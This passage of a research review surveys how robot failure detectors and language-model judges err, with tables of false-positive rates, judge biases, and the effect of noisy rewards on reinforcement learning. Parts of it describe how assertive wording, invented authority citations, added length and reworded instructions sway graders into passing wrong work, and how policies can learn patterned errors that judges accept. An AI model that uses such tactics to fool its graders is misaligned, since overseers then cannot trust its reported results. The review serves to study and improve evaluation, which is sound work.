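RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy of 80.6% hid its tendency to label successes as failures, because its test set contains 960 failures and only 244 successes. On FailBench's balanced clips from the same source, RoboFAC-7B recognized every failure but only one success in 15. A detector with those rates would score 81.1% on the original test set, so the published score and the near-chance FailBench score reflect the same behavior. ViFailback's test set is even more lopsided, with 445 failures and 55 successes, so a detector that always answered "failure" would be right 89% of the time.

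Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the model that each specialist started from, using the same prompt, input and decoding settings.

| Specialist | Specialist's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the differences favors the specialist, though two are tiny. The two models in each pair differ only in the fine-tuning, so the prompt and the test conditions can't explain the losses.

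A likely reason is that the specialists learned the peculiarities of their training data. Many failure datasets each come from one lab with one camera setup, and contain failures that researchers made by disturbing a successful attempt or pairing a recording with the wrong instruction. A detector can do well on such data by recognizing how the failures were made. Guardian's results fit this explanation. On the two FailBench sources from its own developers, it scored 0.85 and 0.74, while its base model scored 0.56 and 0.58. On the other eleven sources used for the average, Guardian scored 0.60 and its base model 0.64.

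RoboFAC-7B needs a different explanation, because it did worse than its base model even on data from its own source (0.53 against 0.68). If its training data were as skewed toward failures as its test data, it could easily have learned to always answer "failure". FailBench doesn't test either explanation directly.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can work, at least on tasks similar to those in the training data. RoboJev-27B, released in October, was trained on about 52,600 records of robot attempts. For part of this data, Chen penalized the detector when its answers moved away from the original model's, to preserve its existing abilities. The detector receives ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other cameras.

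Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 0.88 to 0.95 on 268 attempts by a low-cost arm called the SO-101. These attempts were not in the training data, but some training recordings came from the same physical setup. RoboJev scored 0.78 and the original model 0.79 on 459 attempts from labs and robots outside the fine-tuning data. Chen also measured how often each model ranks a random success above a random failure, which doesn't depend on a threshold. RoboJev scored 0.89 on this measure and the original 0.90, a difference that could be due to chance. A version trained without the penalty scored 0.85, so the penalty probably prevented some of the damage seen in the FailBench specialists, though Chen trained each version only once.

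Chen's tests include much newer general-purpose models than FailBench does:

| Model | SO-101 arm | Unfamiliar labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The general-purpose models received only four frames per attempt, so the comparison with RoboJev isn't fair. The results do suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in FailBench. Even with ten frames, balanced accuracy on the unfamiliar robots stayed below 0.80.

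Chen reports balanced accuracies rather than separate error rates, but these still set an upper limit on the false-positive rate. RoboJev's false-positive rate is at most about 10% on the SO-101 and 44% on the unfamiliar robots. The actual rate on the unfamiliar robots is probably well below 44%, because RoboJev often underestimated those attempts' probability of success. With the usual 50% cutoff, this leads it to reject successful attempts more than it accepts failed ones.

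RoboJev and Opus 5.5 scored higher on a third set of 200 videos from hobbyists and other members of the robotics community, judging 93% and 94% correctly. But these figures cover only the 135 videos in which a person could clearly tell what had happened. The other 65 probably include a disproportionate share of near misses.

### Studies that report false positives separately

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for checking robot behavior and recommends that researchers report false positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labels behind each. Few researchers do this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that report the direction of error and concludes that learned judges tend to accept failures.

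The false-positive rates in Li and colleagues' examples vary widely. Thea, a robot system that checks its own work after each manipulation, made six errors at 90 checkpoints, all false positives. It accepted 6.7% of failed checkpoints and 13.3% of unfinished ones. The detector in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated manipulation benchmark, accepted 61 of 101 failed runs, according to Li and colleagues' reading of its results. They also cite Gumbsch and colleagues' can detector, which had a false-positive rate of 26.1%. Their comparison omits that detector's results on the nut task, where it rejected nearly all successes, so the evidence for a general tendency to accept failures is somewhat weaker than their list suggests.

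*Guardian* (2025) reports a larger test, using its developers' own test sets and an older set of robot failures. The detector accepted about 24% of failed attempts and rejected 9% of successful ones. (The paper uses "false positive" for a success that the detector flags as a failure, the opposite of the usage here.) It did best on failures that are easy to see, recognizing 96% of attempts that made no progress. On FailBench, where most clips come from other sources, Guardian is estimated to accept about 67% of failures and reject 11% of successes. The additional errors on unfamiliar data were therefore mostly accepted failures.

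Several other studies found errors in both directions. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), vision-language models classified the outcomes of 600 attempts by three robot policies, including the reason for any failure. Gemini 3.1 reported contact and an attempted grasp in more than half of the attempts where the gripper had touched nothing. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labelled more than half of one policy's successes as failed grasps.

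*VLAW* describes its detector's direct yes/no answers as overly optimistic, but it also shows that the detector rejected 7 of 22 real successes. *VISOR* (2026) asked models to grade the quality of robot work and found that they often graded too high when a case was borderline or when something went wrong near the end, such as a dropped object.

The labels used to score detectors can also be wrong. In simulation, a short program usually judges success by checking the positions of the objects. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited these programs in three benchmarks. In RoboTwin 2.0, the program passed attempts in which the gripper stopped above a bell without pressing it, and failed some attempts that had worked. Overall, RoboCasa365's checks were too lenient and RoboDojo's were too strict. When a program marks a successful attempt as a failure, a detector that correctly accepts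 the attempt is counted as making a false positive. This could affect some of FailBench's results too, since 600 of its 2,197 clips are simulated.

### A rate depends on the failures in the test

The most carefully controlled measurements come from *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In a simulator, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another or put a cube in a tray. Guan and colleagues created 348 final scenes, including many kinds of failure, and photographed each from four angles. Qwen3.8-27B accepted 10–11% of the failures across two sets of scenes, while the older and smaller Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 21–22%.

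The table puts these figures next to the other separately measured rates. A dash means that the source gives no matching figure.

| Source | Detector and test | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Thea, 90 checkpoints | 7% of failed, 13% of unfinished | 0% |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, simulated cubes | 10–11% | – |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, simulated cubes | 21–22% | – |
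| *Guardian* | Guardian, mostly its developers' own tests | 24% | 9% |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | Detector on the can task | 26% | 0% |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | Same detector on the nut task | 5% | 99% |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, 30 kitchen failures | 27–37% | – |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, 30 kitchen failures | 43–60% | – |
| Li and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0 detector, 101 failed runs | 60% | – |

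Leaving aside detectors that reject nearly everything, it is reasonable to expect a false-positive rate of 10–40% from a capable general-purpose model on a mixed set of failures. Rates around 60% also occur, and the weakest detectors on FailBench probably accept 80% or more. Thea's low figures are based on only six errors. The other lowest rates come from simulated scenes with a few simple objects, so rates on real robots may be higher. Gumbsch and colleagues, for example, report frequent false positives from an untuned detector on a real robot.

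The wording of the instruction can also change the verdict. Li and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-5.1 scored the same robot videos with differently phrased instructions. Replacing individual words changed the verdict between pass and fail for 15% of the videos, and changing the perspective from which the instruction described the task did so for 30%.

An object's position can matter even more. In one common failure in the tray task, the robot holds the cube just above the tray floor and never lets go. Guan and colleagues tested this failure with a low camera in front of the tray, whose rim is 20 millimetres above its floor. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of 160 failures when the bottom of the cube was above the rim, but 148 of 160 when it was below the rim, which could then hide the gap between the cube and the floor. A test with only the higher position would have given a false-positive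 rate of zero.

A detector's false-positive rate can rise as a robot improves. Guan and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the robot's controller using only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the detector had no influence on the training. The success rate averaged 97% during training, compared with 67% for an untrained controller. Far fewer attempts ended with the robot still holding the cube above the tray floor, but in a larger share of those attempts the cube was below the rim. The detector accepted 50% of all failures in which the robot still held the cube, up from 31% for the untrained controller. Because there were far fewer of these failures, the false positives among them fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

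## Why do confident and nearly right outputs pass?

The detector reported a false success because the tray's rim hid the gap beneath the cube from the camera. A language-model judge receives the whole answer, so its false positives need another explanation. Confident wording might sway the judge, or the judge might default to "yes" when the evidence is weak. Robot detectors may share that default, and they may also misread what the camera did record. Experiments have isolated some of these causes, but others are still mostly conjecture.

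### Confident wording

The basic experiment is to change how an answer sounds, but not whether it is right, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this method to catalogue twelve judge biases. To test for deference to authority, for example, they had a language model add an invented book citation to the weaker of two answers. An unbiased judge would still choose the better answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested seven language-model judges for nine of the catalogue's biases in October.

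The 2024 tests compared a judge's verdicts only with each other, so a change from wrong to right counted the same as a change from right to wrong. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, addressed this with JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark built from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. A language model rewrote both answers in each pair, adding a feature such as assertive wording to the worse one and removing it from the better one. Zhou and colleagues kept only the rewritten pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict still matched the human ranking.

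The table shows how often a judge that had chosen the better answer switched to the worse one after the rewriting. Prometheus-7B is a small model fine-tuned for judging, and Skywork-Reward-V2 is a reward model.

| Judge | Assertive wording | Cited authority | Added length | Formatting | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 3.1% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 5.8% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 1.4% |
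| o4-mini | 10.3% | 5.6% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 12.9% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 28.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% | 62.5% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 6.3% | 3.6% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 7.9% |

For 15 of the 18 judges tested, added length changed more verdicts than assertive wording did. Looking thorough therefore seems to help an answer more than sounding confident, at least with these rewrites.

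Some of the switches probably have nothing to do with bias, because any rewriting can change a close verdict. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to right ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. The benchmark may understate how often models similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro go wrong, because the filtering removed pairs that misled that model. The judges date from 2025 or earlier. The figures describe choices between two answers, so they aren't false-positive rates.

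### Does confidence help wrong answers in particular?

JudgeBiasBench can't be used to answer this question because the confident wording was always in the worse answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has the same limitation. In one of its examples, the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens to hair and nails after death, while the wrong answer calls their growth "an indisputable fact". A proper test would need right and wrong answers to the same questions, each in a plain and a confident version.

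*Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges that compare code, comes closer. It attached a note about confident, constructive communication to one of two solutions, and the note helped whichever solution had it. In an easy comparison, putting the note on the wrong solution lowered the judge's probability for the right one from 0.98 to 0.59. In another comparison, the judge gave the right solution a probability of only 0.01 without the note, but chose it with the note. These are a few illustrative cases, and a note about tone isn't the same as a confident answer.

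*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested whether persuasive language, including appeals to authority, affects how AI judges score solutions to mathematics problems. All 14 judges were susceptible and often gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions. This is direct evidence that wording can raise the score of wrong work, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to wrong work, since a judge that raised its scores for every persuasive solution would produce the same result.

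Confidence can also count against an answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases of certainty or doubt to answers and found that they affected all five judges tested. When comparing how well answers followed instructions, the judges chose neutral wording more often than strengthened wording. The effect of confidence also depends on the judge's prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate more assertive moved the probability of the outcome towards it by 4–11 percentage points with the baseline prompt, 0–2 points with one alternative way of prompting, and 8–14 points with another.

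The evidence best fits the view that confident wording, where it helps at all, helps right and wrong answers alike. It would still raise the acceptance rate more for wrong answers, because a lenient judge already accepts nearly all the right ones. The judge in the earlier example accepts 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. If confident wording made every answer look better by the same amount, half a unit on the d′ scale, that judge would accept about 98% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones, increases of three and eighteen points.

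Nearly right answers may pass without any such bias. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a bias, where an irrelevant feature changes the verdict, from an error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see what is wrong. One of their examples of an answer that could cause an error says that the square root of 36 is 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". This has the form of a correct explanation, so the judge has to check the multiplication to reject it, however plainly the answer is worded.

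### A default towards "yes"

If a judge leans towards acceptance, it should be easier to push further that way than towards rejection. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this by changing the worked examples in a judge's prompt. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only text and compared a model's answers to questions about videos with reference answers. Its prompt included four graded examples, and one, two or three of them showed an answer being accepted.

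Ahmad and colleagues used the same answers throughout, 200 from each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error counts. Each row with two accepted examples is an average over two different sets of examples.

| Question set | Accepted examples | Judge accepts | People accept | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
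|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58% | 56.5% | 38% | 27% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55% | 56.5% | 42% | 35% |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86% | 56.5% | 76% | 6% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64% | 63.5% | 42% | 24% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 64% | 63.5% | 46% | 26% |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83% | 63.5% | 71% | 10% |

The judge's acceptance rate was 20–30 points above the human rate with three accepted examples, but it didn't fall below the human rate with three rejected ones. In the other rows, the judge accepted around 40% of wrong answers and rejected about a quarter to a third of right ones. These mistakes roughly cancelled out, so its acceptance rate closely matched the human rate even though many of its verdicts were wrong.

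A few lines of mostly accepted examples in the prompt made the judge more lenient, changing its threshold much more than its ability to tell right from wrong. On NExT-QA, going from one accepted example to three moved the threshold (criterion c) from about −0.2 to −1.1, while the judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) fell only from about 0.9 to 0.8.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "yes". Accepted examples would then add to that bias, while rejected examples would have to cancel it before they had any visible effect. This is an interpretation, because they didn't record the judge's underlying probabilities for "yes" and "no". The acceptance rates don't give it much support either, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of the four tests with balanced examples.

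This comparison also calls for caution because only one set of examples was mostly accepted and only one was mostly rejected, and the mostly accepted set had a different mix of question types. In a further test with a single example, an accepted example gave a score 5 points higher than a rejected one on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA. But swapping one example for another could change the NExT-QA score by as much as 18 points, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence.

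In the experiment, this small judge moved easily towards acceptance but not, within the range tested, towards rejection. A general default towards "yes" is plausible and would fit the high leniency biases that Thakur and colleagues estimated for trivia judges. But it can't apply to every judge and task, since GPT-5.2 rejected far more successful computer tasks than it accepted failed ones.

### What a camera can settle

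For a robot detector, the relevant evidence may be faint or absent. Ordinary video often leaves four things unclear:

- **Contact.** A camera records where surfaces appear to be, not the force between them. Fingers closed around a handle can look much like fingers closed just in front of it. The difference may become visible only when the robot pulls and the drawer moves or stays shut.
- **Seating depth.** A gap of a few millimetres under a peg may show from the side but not from above.
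- **Occlusion.** The gripper often covers the place where it touches the object, and a rim or wall can cover the place where the object should rest.
- **Timing.** Many detectors receive sampled frames instead of the full video. *RoboReward* uses one frame per second when it checks its training examples, so a brief slip or release can fall between two frames. A clip that stops before the robot lets go can't show whether the object stays in place.

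Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how much of the evidence is in the image and how much is in the robot's joint data. In a simulator, a two-armed robot had to pass a cube from one arm to the other or insert a peg. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed naturally, then kept 500 attempts per task that a simple check on the joint data had marked as successes. The simulator's record of the objects showed that 48% of these cube transfers and 32% of these insertions had failed.

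Bedi then trained two small classifiers to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the arm joints, and the other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area in the final image. On cube transfers, the joint classifier found 97% of the false successes and the image classifier found 99%. On peg insertions, the joint classifier found only 65%, while the image classifier found 94%.

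Even the 65% is probably too high for a real robot. The simulator added no sensor noise, and some differences in joint speed were around one part in a thousand, which real sensors would have trouble detecting. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained information about the outcome. Bedi's study used only two tasks and one random seed, and many of the failed cube transfers were ordinary failures that a loose check had missed.

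The 94% is more informative for vision-language models, even though Bedi didn't test any. It shows that the final image can contain enough evidence to judge an insertion, at least with a fixed camera and a clean rendering. The classifier had learned from hundreds of attempts what a seated peg looks like from that viewpoint. A general-purpose detector has to judge a scene it has never seen, which may be why detectors did barely better than guessing on *FailBench*'s assembly clips.

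### Events that never happened

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave full marks for the toy monkey held above a towel, also gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to open a drawer. The robot's gripper missed the handle and ended up to the right of the handle, so the drawer stayed shut.

To look for an explanation, *RoboReward* asked the model to describe each video in detail. The model described the scene in the drawer video accurately, down to a can labelled "Green Beans", but then reported the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. Its description of the monkey video ended with the robot placing the toy on the towel. *RoboReward* suggests that the model works from partial visual evidence and fills in how such a task usually goes.

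That would explain why near misses pass. Most of a near miss looks like a success, so the usual ending is easy to guess. But the descriptions came from a separate prompt and may not reflect how the model reached its scores. The successful drawer opening that the model scored 2 out of 5 is also evidence against this explanation. The model's description stopped with the gripper "ready to grasp" the handle, so it missed a real ending instead of inventing one.

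The monkey example also shows how hard it can be to tell a misreading from missing evidence. *RoboReward* describes the toy as obviously hovering in one passage and the final frame as ambiguous in another. The model misread the picture if the gap is obvious, but if the frame is ambiguous, its error was giving full marks without enough evidence.

### Building near misses from successes

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so *RoboReward* made many of its failure examples from those successes. Each example has a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success), where 4 means the attempt missed a single minor requirement.

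Relabelling pairs the same video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if that was the instruction, a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions for which it should score 1 to 4, a small Qwen model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. Clipping cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point without changing the instruction. With the original demonstrations and human-scored robot attempts included, the dataset has 54,135 examples. People checked all 2,831 examples in the test set.

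These constructed near misses differ somewhat from natural ones. A clipped video shows a competent robot that hasn't finished, whereas a real near miss often shows a robot that has finished and fallen short. Training results suggest that the difference matters. When *RoboReward* trained its smaller model without any constructed failures, the average error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points, but on 1,000 natural attempts from a separate robot evaluation, the error was about 0.80 either way. The constructed failures helped only on the part of the benchmark built in the same way. Both versions had trained on other natural attempts from the separate evaluation, so this doesn't show how constructed failures would help with unfamiliar robots.

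### When rewording the instruction flips the verdict

Other detectors besides GPT-5.1 can also change their verdict on a video when the instruction is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took videos from *RoboReward*'s test set and had GPT-5 reword the instructions. The rewordings replaced individual words, changed the sentence structure, or turned an action into a goal, so that "rotate the cube" became a statement of how the cube should end up. The benchmark has 2,390 trajectories (recorded robot attempts) and 21,673 rewordings.

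The result depends on the rewordings having the same meaning as the original. Three language models compared each rewording with the original, and Jeung and colleagues discarded it if any model flagged a difference, such as "drop" instead of "place". In a sample of 210 rewordings, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators considered different in meaning.

Detectors scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counted as failure and 4 or 5 as success. The table shows the results for instructions reworded from actions to goals or the reverse, the type of rewording that usually had the largest effect.

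| Detector | Trajectories with both verdicts | Rewordings that changed the original verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 5% |
| RoboReward-8B | 11% | 4% |

The first column is higher because one disagreement among several rewordings is enough to count. For someone who uses a single wording, the second column is more relevant. Random variation explains little of the disagreement. When Jeung and colleagues sent the same request ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 points on average, compared with 0.52 across rewordings. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. RoboReward-8B was among the most stable, but its training data came from the same sources as the benchmark.

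ROBORMBENCH measures instability, not leniency. It counts a flip from success to failure the same as the reverse, and its accuracy measure treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable general-purpose model but its average score was still almost a point away from the human one.

Instability can make a judge lenient, depending on how people use its verdicts. If a system tries several wordings and stops at the first pass, a failed attempt gets through if even one wording produces a pass. With one fixed wording, the same instability could produce false negatives as easily as false positives.

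### Missing evidence and the default verdict

The tray experiment distinguishes missing evidence from misread evidence. The detector caught every failure when the camera showed the gap under the cube, but missed most when the rim could hide the gap. Another camera angle might have helped with the tray, but probably not with *FailBench*'s apple clip, where the empty bowl was already visible.

A judge that lacks evidence can err in either direction. If a failure looks exactly like a success, a judge that has to choose can accept both or reject both. Accepting is a reasonable guess only when most attempts succeed. In the tray results, the hidden gap may simply have made the picture look like a success, so they don't prove that the detector would output "yes" for any unclear picture.

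Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can inspect the results of a task themselves. In one database migration, the judge gave a false negative when the prompt included a false "expert" assessment. It failed the run even though it had confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. Without that assessment, it scored the same run 0.99.

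Researchers could measure a judge's default directly by hiding the same evidence in pictures of successes and failures, for example by covering the place where the object should rest. The pictures would then give no reason to prefer either verdict, so the share of "yes" answers would show which verdict the judge favors. None of the robot studies described here ran that test. So far, the evidence that missing information causes false positives is much stronger than the evidence that detectors generally default to "yes" when information is missing.

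## When do false positives damage training?

Researchers who train models on automatic verdicts often warn that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The evidence supports this mainly when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce. When errors are random, both kinds weaken training in much the same way, and training makes the policy worse only if the judge is very inaccurate.

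### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to every attempt it accepts and 0 to every attempt it rejects. Call its false-positive rate a and its false-negative rate b. A success then earns 1 with probability 1 − b, and a failure earns 1 with probability a. If the true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, one line covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

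This is the earlier formula for a judge's reported success rate, applied to a single attempt. It assumes that every failure has the same chance of passing and every success has the same chance of being rejected, regardless of the question or what the answer looks like (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*).

Training algorithms of the kind discussed here make an attempt more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how each one compares with the average, so the first a in the formula drops out. This leaves the average gap in reward between a success and a failure, 1 − a − b, which the two error rates shrink equally. The gap is 0.7 both for the earlier judge, which accepts 95% of successes and 25% of failures, and for its stricter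 counterpart, which accepts 75% and 5%.

Statisticians call 1 − a − b Youden's index, or J. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so Gemini 3 Flash's 0.77 on *FailBench* corresponds to a J of 0.54. A judge of programming feedback that accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones has a J of about 0.2, so roughly four fifths of the signal is lost.

If a + b exceeds 1, J is negative. Failures then receive more reward than successes on average, so training teaches the policy to fail. This can happen even when the judge is not lenient. The detector that Gumbsch and colleagues used on the nut task rejected nearly everything, but its J was about −0.05, so its rewards would slightly favor failure.

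### Does the mix of errors matter?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors would change a policy trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. On average, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards.

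If J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer and eventually vanish. If J is zero, their frequency doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, they replace the correct answers. Random errors would therefore change how fast a policy learns but not what it finally learns. By this theory, training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge.

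Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight attempts per problem. They took the true verdicts from unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check the outputs, then flipped verdicts at random, at rates they chose. They trained the model five times per setting and measured its accuracy on 594 other problems, which was about 12.8% before training.

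| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved wherever J was clearly positive and lost almost all of its ability when J was slightly negative. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points with only false negatives and 1.8 points with only false positives. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are often more damaging, but the difference between these two gains is about eight of the 594 problems.

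They link this result to their theory's predictions for late training, but those predictions are the opposite. The share of wrong answers should eventually fall with the square of training time if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to training time if there are.

However, the J/σ formula predicts the observed order for a weak model. At 13% accuracy, the judge with only false positives accepts about 74% of answers, so σ is 0.44. The judge with only false negatives accepts about 4%, so σ is 0.19 and the advantage of a right answer is about 2.3 times as large. In groups of eight answers, the difference shrinks to roughly 25%, because most of the strict judge's groups contain no accepted answer and give the policy no training signal. The order reverses above 50% accuracy. False negatives may therefore have done less damage in this experiment because a weak model was facing hard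 problems.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates between 5% and 50%. The best validation score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Training without either kind of error reached 0.900 on average.

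This grid can't settle the question either. Nearly every setting rests on a single training run, and all of them use the same random seed. A bigger problem is that Plesner and colleagues applied each error to a whole group of answers at once, turning every passed test in the group into a fail, every failed test into a pass, or both. If only one of these happened, all the answers had the same score and the algorithm had nothing to compare. If both happened, the ranking reversed. With error rates a and b, the chance of a reversal is a × b, and the chance that the comparison disappears is a + b − 2ab. Swapping a and b changes neither chance, so the design guaranteed that the two kinds of error had the same effect, apart from a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

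Their better-replicated result, from three to six runs per setting, is for equal rates of false positives and false negatives. They flipped all the verdicts in a group with the same probability. On average, this lowered scores by less than one point at rates up to 20% and by about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. At 40%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.817, and at 50% it fell to 0.599.

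The effect of random errors depends on how they are grouped as well as how often they occur. Flipping 10% of whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, while flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual answers gave 0.864, though the second figure comes from only two runs. Flipping by group either keeps or reverses each group's ranking. Individual flips scramble the ranking within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation can then change how much each error counts.

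### Where the formula breaks down

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning. Some results don't fit this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only slow progress. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which should leave a lasting gap according to Rad and colleagues' own theory.

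Random rewards can also improve a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a set of mathematics problems when its rewards were entirely random, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and their explanations include a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing behaviors, and test problems that the model had already seen. Either way, what a model learned beforehand can affect the result more than J does.

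### The argument that false positives are worse

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a much stronger conclusion about false positives. They trained agents to play games by following a list of instructions. A vision-language model gave extra rewards based on how similar the agent's recent behavior was to the current instruction. This kind of judge, which is older than the yes/no detectors in the previous sections, turns the images and the text into lists of numbers and compares them.

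Their theoretical argument treats these rewards as estimates of the future reward the agent can expect from its current position. An earlier result in reinforcement learning caps part of the agent's shortfall if the estimates are pessimistic, meaning that the estimate for any position is no higher than what the best next action offers, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the position that follows. A single false positive can break this condition by making a position look better than it is. Huang and colleagues argue that false negatives, which make positions look worse, keep the estimates pessimistic and the cap in place.

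Without a cap, the damage could be large but won't necessarily be. The condition also compares each position with the next, so an estimate that is too low can break it too. Suppose a corridor has a correct estimate of 0.8 and leads only to one room. If a false negative lowers the room's estimate to 0, the best action from the corridor offers 0, which is below 0.8. The condition then fails even though neither estimate is too high.

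Huang and colleagues then ran an experiment with artificial errors. They built a simulated judge that used the game's internal state to determine exactly which subgoals the agent had reached. They created false negatives by removing a percentage of the rewards for real subgoals, and false positives by adding a one-time reward of 0.1, a tenth of a real subgoal's reward, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The agents with false positives scored lower.

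### Cutting false positives with BiMI

The same paper proposes a reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information, which accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. It has two parts:

- **A threshold.** Huang and colleagues collected examples of behavior that really did match its instruction, and set the threshold so that about 90% of them would pass. The agent earns 1 the first time its similarity score reaches the threshold, and nothing for staying above it.
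- **A discount for frequent rewards.** BiMI subtracts the instruction's share of all recent passes, and never lets the result go below zero. If the judge keeps detecting "climbing the ladder" while the agent does other things, that instruction becomes worth less.

The table shows average scores for Pixl2R, one version of the similarity judge. The scores combine success rates across subtasks, and higher is better. The exploration bonus is a separate reward for seeing new things and doesn't depend on the instructions.

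| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
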